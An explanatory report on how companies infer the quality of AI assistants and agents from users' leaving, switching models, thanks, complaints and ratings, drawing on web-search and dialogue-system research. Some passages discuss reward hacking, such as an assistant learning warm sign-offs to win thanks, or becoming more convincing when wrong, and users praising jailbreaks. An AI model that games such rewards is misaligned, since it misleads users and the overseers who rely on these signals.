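# User disengagement and satisfaction as implicit feedback in deployed AI assistants and agents

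## What a deployed assistant can learn from its users' behaviour

Companies that run AI assistants, such as chatbots, voice assistants and coding agents, seldom learn directly whether a conversation went well, because few users fill in a survey or press a rating button. The companies therefore infer quality from things users do anyway, such as rephrasing a question, leaving, saying thanks or coming back the next day. Researchers call this information implicit feedback. Engineers of web search and telephone dialogue systems worked on it from the late 1990s and ran into most of its difficulties early.

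Suppose a user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the sales for March. The assistant offers one. The user replies that the dates are in column C, not column B, the assistant corrects the formula, and the user copies it and writes nothing more. The company's log now contains the text and time of all four messages, the version of the model that answered, and the press of the copy button. It also shows that the user sent no further message, but it does not record the outcome. The formula may have worked, so the user had no reason to write again. It may have returned an error, after which the user gave up and asked a colleague. Or it may have produced a plausible but wrong total, in which case even the user does not know that the conversation failed.

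An agent is an assistant that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. It leaves a longer record, called a trajectory, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. The results can show, for example, whether a database accepted a new entry, but whether the user wanted that entry still has to be inferred.

### Terms, and a boundary that moves

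A signal is any observable event in a conversation or its log that someone reads as evidence about quality. The correction about column C and the silence at the end are both signals. Implicit feedback is what an observer infers from signals that users produce in normal use. Explicit feedback is what users give specifically to judge quality, such as a star rating or a survey answer.

Researchers differ on which signals count as implicit feedback and which as explicit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a heart that the user deliberately presses on a reply "implicit". In *TRACE*, an Amazon paper on repairing faulty agents, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) file session abandonment under "explicit" signals, although their abstract lists "abandonment cues" among the implicit ones. Anyone comparing figures across papers therefore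 has to go by the user action measured, not the label.

From here on, this report classifies feedback as implicit or explicit by the user's purpose. Leaving is implicit feedback because people ordinarily leave for their own reasons, not to grade a product. Expressed satisfaction, which consists of thanks, "that worked" and heart reactions, is also implicit when users offer it unasked in normal use. The same words typed into a feedback form would be explicit. Heart reactions are a borderline case, since some users no doubt press the heart as a grade.

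Each of these events is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the company wants to know but nobody can measure directly. Companies also use proxies for the product as a whole. Engagement is how much and how often people use it, regardless of what they get from it. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set time. Han and colleagues, for example, count people as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. Both measures can easily diverge from quality. The spreadsheet user, who needed two attempts, produced more engagement than someone who got the right formula at once.

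### Clicks in web search

Search engines also had full logs but unknown outcomes. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims proposed training a search engine on the links that people clicked. Clicks can't be read as direct judgments of relevance. Users look only at the top of the list, so a page at rank 10,000 gets no clicks however good it is, and they click the most promising result they see even when all the results they see are poor. Joachims cited logs from a search engine for Carnegie Mellon's computer science pages, in which three ranking methods had almost the same average rank of clicked links (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04), although people judged the methods to be substantially different in quality.

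Comparing results with each other avoids this objection. If a user reads from the top and clicks results 1, 3 and 7, the user must have seen result 2 and skipped it. Result 3 is then probably more relevant than result 2, and result 7 is probably more relevant than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks don't show whether result 1 or result 3 is more relevant.

Joachims turned each such pair into a constraint: the preferred page should score higher than the one the user skipped. A page's score is a weighted sum of features, including its rank in other engines and the overlap between its title and the query. A variant of the support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm, then looks for weights that break these constraints as little as possible.

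About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund used the experimental engine for three weeks and supplied 260 training queries. Joachims then merged the learned ranking with Google's into a single list, without showing users which engine each link came from, and counted the clicks. Users clicked more of the links from the learned ranking on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. On the other 46, there was no difference or no click at all. The result holds for a small group with a shared interest in scientific papers. The evaluation is also partly circular, because clicks served as both the training data and the measure of success. It is less circular than it looks, since the merged list removes the advantage of position and earlier work had found that such comparisons agree with manual judgements of relevance. Later systems have repeated this circularity.

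Further studies mostly supported reading clicks as relative preferences between results. Joachims, Granka and colleagues, in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, tracked searchers' eye movements on the results page and compared their clicks with manual judgements. They called clicks "informative but biased" and found that the preferences inferred from them were reasonably accurate on average. Radlinski and Joachims also used the chains of queries that people type when a search fails, a forerunner of the rephrased question in chat. Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, in *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, showed that data on user behaviour significantly improved the order of the top results in a large evaluation over 3,000 queries and 12 million interactions with a popular search engine.

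A result that a judge rates as relevant may still not satisfy the searcher. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) compared searchers' behaviour with their own ratings of satisfaction. People at work used a browser that recorded their activity and asked them to judge each page they visited and each search session as a whole. Their behaviour was associated with their stated satisfaction. For individual pages, the best models combined clicks, time spent on the results page, and how the user left a result or ended the session. How users left was therefore informative about their satisfaction, though the mere fact that they left may not be.

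### Satisfaction over the telephone

The spoken dialogue systems of the 1990s, which gave out train times or booked flights by telephone, posed a harder problem. A conversation contains no list of alternatives that the user saw and passed over, so the comparison that rescued clicks is not available. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to take users' survey answers as the standard and to work out which measurable features of a dialogue predict them. Their formula is

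Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success as the agreement, corrected for chance, between the facts that caller and system exchanged, such as the departure city and the time, and the facts that the task required: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the observed share of matches and P(E) is the share expected by chance. The cᵢ are costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N converts each measure into standard deviations from its mean, so that seconds and utterances are comparable. The weights α and wᵢ come from linear regression on the survey ratings.

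Once a company has the weights, it can stop surveying callers and predict their satisfaction from the other measures. Walker and colleagues cautioned against reusing a formula for other systems or tasks.

A few years later, Walker, Passonneau and Boland tested the method on real data in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, using 662 dialogues with nine travel-planning systems. Four measures explained 37% of the variance in user satisfaction: whether the caller completed the assigned trip, how long the task took, how accurately the system recognised words, and how long the system's turns were. Completion had by far the largest weight. Adding measures of what the systems did in their turns, such as asking, confirming or presenting a price, raised the variance explained to 42%. The researchers had not yet tested the models on new dialogues.

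For present-day assistants, some details of that study matter more than its percentages. The strongest predictor of satisfaction was task completion, which annotators had to label by hand because it was not in the log. They also found that some callers had booked a trip other than the assigned one, and the transcripts suggested that some of them had done so as a rational response to a system that kept mishearing them. If the log had recorded only "booking made", these bookings would have looked like successes. Oddly, longer system turns also predicted higher satisfaction, and the researchers could not explain why. They suspected that these were the turns in which the system offered flights, but found no support for this when they tested it.

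Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009) noted in *A closer look at quality judgments of spoken dialog systems* that nobody had yet found a model of these judgments that applied across systems and users.

Another group of researchers developed a scheme called Interaction Quality, which replaces the caller's rating with expert ratings. Several experts read a dialogue and score every exchange from 1 to 5, and a program learns to estimate the median score from automatically logged features. Expert scores are easier to collect than callers' ratings, and they show where a conversation went wrong. In a study with 38 users, the experts' scores correlated with the users' own at 0.66, so the experts captured much but not all of the users' impression.

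Ling and Yao (2020), in *IQ-Net*, found that models of Interaction Quality relied on internal features such as the speech recogniser's confidence in what it had heard. This caused problems in large commercial products. At Amazon's Alexa, many teams update components in parallel, and a new recogniser can shift the whole confidence scale, so the same score means something different even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

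### Three uses and two questions

Companies put these signals to three uses, and the uses tolerate error to very different degrees.

The most modest use is triage, which means choosing which conversations or trajectories a person should read. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026), a paper from the cloud company DigitalOcean, defines signals as descriptive markers that a trajectory may be informative and does not treat them as quality scores. A false alarm does little harm in triage, because a reviewer who opens the spreadsheet conversation sees that the second formula was right and moves on. A miss is worse, because a failure that sets off no signal, like the plausible wrong total, goes unread.

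Companies also use signals to compare versions of a product. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to two or more versions and compare the outcomes. With enough users, a signal can be wrong about many individual conversations and still rank the versions correctly, as long as its errors affect each version equally. But a change to the product can easily make the errors unequal. If the new version ends every answer with a question, for example, more users will reply, so it will score higher on reply count whether or not its answers have improved.

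Training is the most demanding use of a feedback signal. Developers train a reward model to predict a score, such as the probability that users will react well to a reply, and then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. The idea goes back to the telephone systems. In 1998 Walker, Litman and Kamm suggested that a PARADISE formula could predict how well future versions would perform and also provide feedback for the agent to learn from. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017) trained a dialogue system on estimated Interaction Quality instead of task success, and it performed about as well or better. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how real callers would have responded to the system.

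Reward hacking is a danger specific to training, in which an assistant learns to raise the measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. For example, an assistant that learned to end every conversation warmly might be thanked more often without giving better answers.

Two questions therefore apply to any signal: what it is evidence of in the current product, and whether it remains evidence of that once developers select or train for it. Answering the first does not settle the second. For example, thanks may correlate with correct answers among replies that were not written to get thanks. Training for thanks favours any reply that gets them, including kinds that were rare when the correlation was measured, so the correlation may no longer hold.

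Users can rate an assistant's answers highly even when their accuracy is low, and this can happen before any such training. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, a recent revival of PARADISE, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, to check whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from US health-privacy law. The programmers' average ratings of its answers were between 3.27 and 3.34 on a four-point agreement scale. Measured against expert judgements, the assistant's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.381 out of 1 for whether the program met a requirement and 0.203 for where in the code the evidence lay.

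The researchers then fitted a PARADISE formula to the programmers' survey ratings. Satisfaction fell with longer replies and rose when the assistant took the initiative, while task success dropped out of the model. With 32 dialogues and 21 candidate predictors, the regression is weak evidence that correctness made no difference. But the gap between ratings and accuracy does not depend on the regression, and it led the researchers to warn, "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expected such training to produce an assistant whose wrong answers were more convincing.

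## Disengagement: when leaving means failure and when it means success

The user who copied the spreadsheet formula and wrote nothing more had either finished the job or given up on it. Both count as disengagement, which covers any withdrawal from the interaction: leaving, asking for a human, dropping the task, or no longer using the product. To learn from these events, a company has to know how often each kind follows a failure rather than a success.

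### What the log shows, and when

| Kind of disengagement | Trace in the log | Delay | A harmless reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated exit ("talk to a human") | The user's words, or a press of a hand-over button | None | The task needs a person's authority, such as a large refund |
| Silent abandonment | No further event | Whatever time limit the company sets | The answer was enough |
| Dropping the task | The next message concerns something else | One message | The first task is done |
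| Shorter replies | Falling message length | Several messages | Only details are left to settle |
| Switching to another model | A choice in a menu, sometimes followed by the same request | None | Curiosity, or a usage limit |
| Leaving the product for good | No more sessions | Weeks or months, and never certain | The user's course or project has ended |

A request for a human is the easiest of these signals to interpret, because users say what they want. Simple text matching finds many such requests. Chen and colleagues group them with strongly negative remarks, and they treat disengagement as the end of a conversation or close to it. A user who rephrases is still trying. In automated telephone menus, callers could press 0 to reach a person, and a practitioner writing on tianpan.co in 2026 describes this as an early way of counting frustrated callers. But some callers press 0 before trying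 the menu.

Silent abandonment is harder to define because someone has to decide how long the silence must last. Microsoft's Bing ends a session after 30 minutes without activity, whereas researchers at Google have waited 24 hours before calling a query abandoned. Suppose the spreadsheet user tests the formula for 45 minutes and then comes back to complain. The log would show an abandoned session and a new one under the 30-minute limit, but a single conversation that includes the complaint under the 24-hour limit. Chen and colleagues look for abandonment only where the system can observe the end of a session. They also warn that their test data may contain too little disengagement because a language model simulated the users.

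The meaning of a change of subject depends on what came before it. If a user asks for a chart after receiving a working formula, the first task is done. The same request after three broken formulas suggests that the user has given up on the formula. Zhao and colleagues list semantic drift, a shift in what the conversation is about, as a sign of dissatisfaction, and they have a language model assess it together with the rest of the exchange. Shorter replies are even weaker evidence. Bored and contented users may both write "ok", and someone who always writes three words has not withdrawn. Reply length is more informative when compared with the same person's earlier messages.

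### Good abandonment in web search

A search can succeed even if the user leaves without clicking a result. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called an abandonment good if the results page itself met the user's need, as when someone looks up the weather in New York and reads the forecast at the top of the page. They argued from Google's logs that search engineers had been mistaken to count a query with no click and no follow-up as a failure. Their data came from one week in autumn 2008, in six samples of 400 or 1,000 abandoned queries from phones and PCs in the United States, Japan and China.

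A query log does not contain what people wanted, so the researchers judged it themselves. They first read only the query and asked whether an ideal results page could have answered it. This produced an upper bound on good abandonment:

| Country | Phones | PCs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then looked at the pages Google had returned, which on average clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable PC queries.

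Both steps depend on guesses about users' intentions, and one of the researchers gave a counterexample from his own searching. While watching a basketball game, he searched for "iupui", one of the teams. Under the study's rules, this counted as a search for a home page, which a results page cannot replace. But he only wanted to know the university's name, and he stopped after reading it in the results.

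In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues asked 60 people to carry out five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a recent sports score, and to rate their satisfaction after each one. This produced only 461 usable abandoned queries, so the researchers also paid judges to rate 3,895 more from the logs of a digital assistant. The judges saw each query, a screenshot of its results, and the queries before and after it. The first two judges of a query agreed 73% of the time, so outsiders often could not tell whether a user had left satisfied.

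The simplest rule is to assume that anyone who leaves without clicking or rephrasing is satisfied. Of the queries that count as successes under this rule, only 45% in the user study and 49% in the judged data had satisfied the user.

Williams and colleagues made more progress by looking at what people did before they left. They trained a classifier on swipes, how long each part of the page was in view, and features of the query and session. It was right for 75% of the abandoned queries in the user study and 68% of the judged ones. Labelling every query a failure would have been right for 68% and 55%, so the gain is modest. Total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. Time spent with an answer in view had a weak positive correlation, and people who swiped more tended to be less satisfied.

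Williams and colleagues left out some of their most useful features because the search engine controls them. Certain answer boxes, such as a weather report, can help predict satisfaction, but the engine decides whether to show them. If engineers tuned the engine to a measure that included these features, it could raise its score by ranking weather boxes highly for everyone. Adding such features raised accuracy to 78% and 70%, but the researchers still preferred features that depend mainly on the user.

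Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) observed in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* that all earlier work on predicting good abandonment had used hand-labelled data outside a running search engine.

Most chat replies resemble a search engine's weather box more than its list of links, because they put the answer in front of the user, who has nothing to click and no need to write back. A satisfied user naturally reads the reply and leaves. Search engine developers had to learn to allow for this behavior, known as good abandonment. In chat, it is the ordinary way for a successful conversation to end, but a failed conversation can end the same way.

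### How much a signal should change the estimate

How far an event should shift a company's opinion of a session depends on how much more common the event is in successes than in failures. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds of success after the signal = prior odds of success × P(signal given success) / P(signal given failure)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 does not change the estimate, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more informative the signal is.

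Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of an assistant's sessions succeed, and that users leave silently in 60% of the successes and 50% of the failures. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. In 1,000 sessions, 420 of the 570 silent departures would be successes. Learning that a user left silently would therefore raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of success only from 70% to 74%.

Now suppose users ask for a human in 1% of the successes and 15% of the failures. The ratio is 1/15, so the odds of success fall to about 0.16 and the chance of success to 13%. In the same 1,000 sessions, 52 users would ask for a human, and 45 of those sessions would be failures. A request for a human is therefore a good reason to read a conversation, but the assistant failed 300 times, so reading only those conversations would miss 85% of the failures.

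The inference also depends on how often the assistant succeeds overall. If the same assistant succeeded in 95% of sessions, and users still asked for a human in 1% of successes and 15% of failures, a session with such a request would have a 56% chance of being a success. Successes would be so common that those with a request would outnumber the failures with one.

Williams and colleagues' results allow the same calculation with real data. In the judged data, about 45% of the abandoned queries had satisfied the user. Users did not rephrase after 88% of the satisfying queries and 75% of the unsatisfying ones, a ratio of 1.17. Knowing that a user left without rephrasing therefore raises the estimated chance of satisfaction only from 45% to 49%. The ratio in the user study was higher, about 1.7, but the labels there favoured the rule because the researchers marked every query before the last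 one in a task as a failure.

To estimate these ratios for its own product, a company needs a set of sessions whose outcomes it knows. End-of-session surveys are a bad source because users who left after the first bad answer never see them (tianpan.co). The ratios also change with the product. If the company hides the button for reaching a human, fewer people will press it after a failure, even though the assistant fails as often as before. An analyst can multiply the ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent among successes and among failures. Rephrasing twice and then asking for a human is often a single episode of frustration, which multiplying would count more than once.

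### When a bug made people search more

Leaving is weak evidence of failure, but measuring how much people use a product can also mislead a company, because usage may rise when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

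People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the poor results made the advertisements more relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search among their main long-term goals, and by short-term changes in searches and revenue, the bug looked like a great success. Kohavi and colleagues expected such gains to be temporary, because users would come to prefer a competitor.

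A single case is enough to show that more use can accompany worse service, but not that it usually does. A better product may well attract more use too, so we can't tell from a rise in use alone whether the service got better or worse. For instance, a companion app that discourages goodbyes also gets longer sessions.

### Why Bing counted return visits

Kohavi and colleagues looked for a better measure by splitting the number of queries into parts:

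queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users is not a useful metric in an A/B test, since the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session are ambiguous because a rise may mean that people need more attempts, while a fall may mean that they find things faster or give up sooner. Kohavi and colleagues wanted this number to fall only if users still completed their tasks, but a search engine cannot easily observe task completion. They therefore turned to sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often, and made it a key component of the criterion by which Bing judged experiments. In a later textbook chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, the criterion balances revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, since revenue alone could lead a company to fill its site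 with ads.

Return visits avoid the ambiguity of a user leaving without comment, because users have had a chance to find out whether the answer worked before deciding whether to return. A user whose spreadsheet formula returned an error might leave the same way as one whose formula was right, but be less likely to come back with the next problem. This measure still misses failures that users never notice, such as a plausible but wrong total.

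It is also a blunt instrument. In most experiments a longer test gives a more precise result, because more users take part. For sessions per user this hardly happens. The uncertainty of a percentage change depends on the standard deviation divided by the mean, and then on the square root of the number of users:

width of the confidence interval ∝ (standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users)

As a test runs longer, the gap between heavy and occasional users widens, and the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. In a sample of Bing users followed over 31 days, this growth almost cancelled the benefit of the additional users, so the whole expression changed by less than 10%. The remedy is to include more users per day, which a company with a small user base may not be able to do.

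### Leaving for good

Churn, the loss of users for good, appears to be the most serious negative feedback a user can give, and it takes the longest to observe. Logs can never confirm it, because a user who has been away for two months may still return.

Kohavi and colleagues found that a bad experience can affect users for months. Bing reused the same groups of users from one experiment to the next. After one 47-day experiment ended, the difference in sessions per user between its two groups took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a bug gave users a really bad experience, and three months later the affected groups had still not fully returned to their earlier levels. Bing had assigned the users at random, so the experience itself is the likely cause. The example also shows that a company can drive people away well before the loss appears in a monthly report.

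The causes of disengagement are much harder to separate outside an experiment. People stop using an assistant when they finish a degree, change jobs, run short of money or find a rival product. Others only appear to leave. A person who deletes their browser cookies looks like one lost user and one new one, which Kohavi and colleagues mention as a source of noise. Even when the assistant is to blame, the log doesn't show which conversation led the user to leave. An A/B test reduces the problem of unrelated causes because they affect both groups about equally.

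Users can also stop using a product for some tasks while still using it for others. Li and colleagues found that searches for local businesses were the largest class of potentially good abandonments on Chinese PCs but made up less than 3% of those on Chinese phones. Google's pages often answered these queries poorly. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that phone users, for whom typing was a burden, had tried such searches before and stopped. If they are right, a product can have few recorded failures in an area because its users no longer ask about that area.

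Companies also base smaller decisions on continued use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since August 2026 ChatGPT has ranked plugins, which connect it to other services, partly by whether people keep using them after installation. This works better than counting installations, but it puts tools that people need only once a year, such as one for filing taxes, at a disadvantage.

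### Switching models, and the fate of the GPT-5 router

ChatGPT users can often choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before it answers. When a user reads one model's answer and then puts the same question to the other, the logged switch resembles a skipped search result in Joachims's work, because the user has seen one option and moved on to another. Switching to the reasoning model suggests that the first answer was too shallow, and switching to the fast model suggests that the first answer was not worth the wait, though neither switch proves that the first answer was wrong.

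In August 2025, OpenAI built this signal into GPT-5's router, a program that examines each request and picks a model for it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* states that the company continuously trains the router on "real signals, including when users switch models". The other signals it names are how often users prefer particular responses and how often answers are correct. Correctness is an important addition because a router trained only on switching would learn nothing from users who believed a wrong answer.

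Switching is also a weak signal because only people who know about the other models can switch. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took GPT-5 to be a single model at launch, so those who stayed with the router's choice may not have known they could choose another. The router also reduced the evidence available from switching, because OpenAI had designed it so that people wouldn't need the menu where they used to switch models.

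Many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception. The same month, OpenAI let users choose manually between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). On 11 December 2025, it removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. After that, they got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

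OpenAI said in its release notes that it rolled back the router to maximise choice, and told WIRED that the affected users preferred the standard chat experience. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), a person familiar with the matter gave WIRED another reason, which was that the router had lowered the number of daily active users. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and most consumers do not want to wait, even for a better answer.

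If that account is right, the router is the reverse of the Bing bug, because people used ChatGPT less even though some of them were getting answers from a stronger model. However, the evidence is thin, since it rests on one unnamed source who gave no figure for the decline. The router was also expensive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Even if daily users did fall, that would not show whether the answers were bad or just slow. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure answer quality separately from waiting time.

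Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reported that it became an optional setting under a "Configure" menu in March 2026. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from the fast model to reasoning for these subscribers as well, except for safety purposes. Three weeks later, it introduced a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT that can begin to answer while it is still thinking and add findings as they arrive. Users can start reading sooner, which removes some of the delay that may have driven them away from the router.

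### Absent users and working agents

A user who does nothing for an hour has probably stopped using a chat assistant, but may be waiting for an agent to finish. Since August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to give its Work agent a task on some websites that require a login and then step away while it continues. In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run on their own cloud computers, make progress between conversations and bring results back for review. If a user asks such an agent to compare electricity tariffs and then goes to bed, a rule based on 30 minutes of silence would wrongly count the session as abandoned.

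For agents, a user's absence should be measured from when the user is needed again, which is when the agent delivers a result or pauses for permission to make a payment. If the user leaves a permission request unanswered for a week, the task cannot finish, and it is reasonable to guess that the user has abandoned it. If the user opens a result but doesn't reply, their silence is as ambiguous as it is at the end of a chat. A result the user never opens is more worrying, though they may have stopped needing it while the agent was working.

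Return visits are also hard to interpret. A capable agent may finish in one visit what used to take five, so its sessions per user could fall because it has improved. Other changes raise the count. Some ChatGPT tasks now start by themselves when an email arrives, which adds activity to the log while the user is away. Since October 2026 dots have also been able to text updates to some users, so a user may return only because the agent sent a message. A company that treats return visits as a sign of satisfaction should therefore count the visits users begin on their own separately from those the agent prompts.

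## Expressed satisfaction: what thanks, complaints and ratings show

A user who writes "perfect, thank you" or "that's wrong" gives a company much better evidence than one who leaves without commenting. But users often write such things before they know whether the answer is any good, and many never write them.

### Four things people call satisfaction

A shop owner asks an assistant for a script that removes duplicate entries from a customer list. The assistant writes one within seconds and adds a friendly explanation. The owner replies "Brilliant, thank you so much!" and gives the conversation five stars in a pop-up survey. The next morning the owner runs the script, which treats any two people with the same surname and postcode as duplicates and deletes forty real customers. The owner restores a backup and spends the afternoon cleaning the list by hand.

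Whether this user was satisfied depends on what the word means.

| Sense of "satisfied" | When the user can judge | Where it may show | The shop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the moment | On reading a reply | Thanks, a heart, a thumbs-up | Delighted |
| Verdict on the whole conversation | When it ends | A star rating or survey | Five stars |
| Verdict after trying the result | Minutes to months later | "That worked", or a complaint in a later session | The script failed |
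| Lasting benefit | Weeks to years later | Almost never in a log | An afternoon lost, though perhaps a lesson about testing scripts on a copy |

The thanks and the five stars were sincere, but they were based on how the script looked. Conversely, someone who has to correct an assistant four times may give the conversation two stars and still end up with a script that works for years.

Most measures in this field capture the user's approval at the moment or their verdict on the conversation, because both can be collected before the user leaves. That may help explain why the programmers who used Copilot CLI gave favourable ratings to answers that experts often judged wrong. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish the senses of satisfaction. If the owner says thanks ten seconds after receiving a script, nobody has run it yet. A message such as "I ran it on the whole list and it works" gives a verdict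 after a trial, although the owner may still not have noticed the missing customers.

### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed a scheme in 2024 for sorting what users write about a reply, with one positive class and four negative ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopted it for a closer study of chat logs. Applied to the shop owner's script, the classes look like this:

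| Class | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Approves of the reply | "Great job!" |
| Rephrasing | Makes the same request in other words | "I want each customer to appear only once" |
| Error without correction | Points out that the reply is wrong | "That's not right" |
| Error with correction | Also explains how to put it right | "That's not right, compare the email addresses" |
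| Asking for clarification | Asks for information the reply left out | "Where do the deleted rows go?" |

A correction is most useful to a developer because it contains part of the right answer. A complaint such as "That's not right" shows only that something failed, and a rephrased request doesn't show whether the assistant misread the user or the user worded the request badly.

This scheme defines "negative" broadly. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot, which they take to imply that the first plot did not fully satisfy the request. They may be right, but the user may also have liked the plot and thought of the label only on seeing it. Another scheme, by Shaikh and colleagues, has separate classes for follow-ups and for moving on to the next request, neither of which counts as feedback. Two careful annotators could disagree about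 whether the y-axis message is feedback.

Some messages also contain two kinds of feedback. One user wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", both praising the reply and reporting that it was incomplete. Liu and colleagues found only five such messages among 443. They gave each a single label, so their counts omit the other kind of feedback.

### Praise and complaint in two sets of chat logs

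Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to anonymous models in order to compare them. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, so it is closer to everyday use. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the opening one. This is how many of those messages contained feedback of any kind:

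| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Negative feedback was frequent in the later messages, and praise was rare throughout.

These shares overstate how often users in general react to an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already labelled feedback in every one of the LMSYS conversations. All the conversations in both columns also had at least two user messages, which excludes everyone who asked one question and left. People who keep writing to an assistant mostly want something changed, since those who are content have no reason to continue.

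The labels are reasonably reliable. Two researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.74 when they chose between positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 when they also separated the four negative classes.

Liu and colleagues found that, in two collections of chat logs, requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than other requests. They needed far more examples than they could read, so they used a language model to find feedback in the logs, though its accuracy was far from perfect. From each collection, they took 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew negative feedback, and 1,000 at random, and scored them with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the assistant for answering improper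 requests that it might have refused.

The quality of the requests, meaning how well written and specific they were, was also compared, and the results differed between the two collections. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a hard and concrete question. In LMSYS, they had the lowest, and many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to go on. A company that counted this praise as a sign of quality would credit the model for breaking its own rules. The differences were small in both comparisons, so most praise probably has nothing to do with jailbreaking. But praise is so rare that a modest number of jailbreakers can account for a noticeable part of it.

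Complaints in the LMSYS and WildChat logs were mainly about unsatisfactory answers rather than justified refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate was much the same whether users had reacted well, badly or not at all. The models were early ones, including Vicuna-13B and the GPT models of 2023, so users of current assistants may complain about other things.

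### Who speaks up

Liu and colleagues could study only what users wrote. A company that wants to know how satisfied its users are overall also has to account for those who wrote nothing, who may differ from the rest.

Ratings can greatly understate satisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 800 are satisfied and 200 are not. Only 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up, which gives 8 ratings. The dissatisfied users have more reason to respond, and 4% of them press thumbs-down, which also gives 8. The company's dashboard then shows 50% approval, although 80% of users are satisfied.

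In general:

odds in the ratings = true odds of satisfaction × (response rate of the satisfied / response rate of the dissatisfied)

Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and the response rates are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the ratings come out even. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. With a million users, the company would have 8,000 ratings of each kind and would still estimate the odds as even.

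A company that accepts that the level is wrong can still watch for changes, as long as the two response rates stay the same. An ordinary redesign can shift them. In the last row of the following table, the company makes the buttons more prominent, and 3% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users now press them.

| What happens | Truly satisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
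| Starting point | 80% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| The assistant improves | 90% | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| The buttons become more prominent | 80% | 24 | 10 | 71% |

On the dashboard, the new buttons look slightly better than halving the number of dissatisfied users.

Users may type thanks or complaints at different rates than they click rating buttons. If 20% of the satisfied users in the example typed thanks and 10% of the dissatisfied ones typed complaints, the company would count 160 positive messages and 20 negative ones, or 89% approval. The button ratings from the same 1,000 people would suggest that they were evenly divided.

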